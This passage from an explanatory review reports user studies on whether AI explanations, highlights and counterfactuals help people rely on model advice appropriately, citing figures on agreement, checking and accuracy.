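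The design also made it hard for an explanation of uncertainty to help. Warren and colleagues balanced the claims so that confident verdicts were wrong as often as hesitant ones. Participants still used 63% of the confident verdicts and 47% of the hesitant ones, a preference that did not make them more accurate. An explanation could help only by exposing a flaw in how the model had read the documents, and some participants reported finding such flaws. With a calibrated model, the same explanations might be more useful, but so would the confidence percentage alone.

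In the medical experiment, highlighted words made people agree with the model significantly more often overall. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so the highlights didn't help people tell them apart. The diagram didn't change agreement much, but people who saw it searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

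Explanations reduced checking in the fact-checking experiment too. Of the participants who received no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% in the groups with explanations. Yet participants named the documents as a basis for their decisions more often than anything else the system showed them. Warren and colleagues found no effect of the explanations on trust, although participants rated the explanations as more helpful than the repeated verdict.

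### Other studies of explanations and reliance

Studies of ordinary explanations have found similar results. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a study of advice based on several kinds of input, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that explanations raised people's average confidence in their decisions from 3.61 to 3.81 without making the decisions more accurate.

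*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) tested counterfactuals on 236 people who estimated house prices with a model's help. Counterfactuals that gave a single alternative value for a feature had no significant effect. Those that gave a range of values improved people's estimates and led them to hand more decisions to the model. But when the model's prediction was hidden, none of the groups that had seen explanations was significantly better at guessing it than the group that had not. The extra reliance was mostly harmless here, because the model's estimates tended to be better than people's own, but it would make their estimates worse on inputs where the model is unreliable.

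Another approach shows people the evidence for and against each possible answer without the model's recommendation. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) cites an experiment in which hiding the recommendation improved decisions, but its own test of showing evidence on both sides found no improvement, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence. In the envelope example, the clerk would see which marks favour a 4 and which favour a 9, and would then have to read the digit, which is work the classifier was meant to save.
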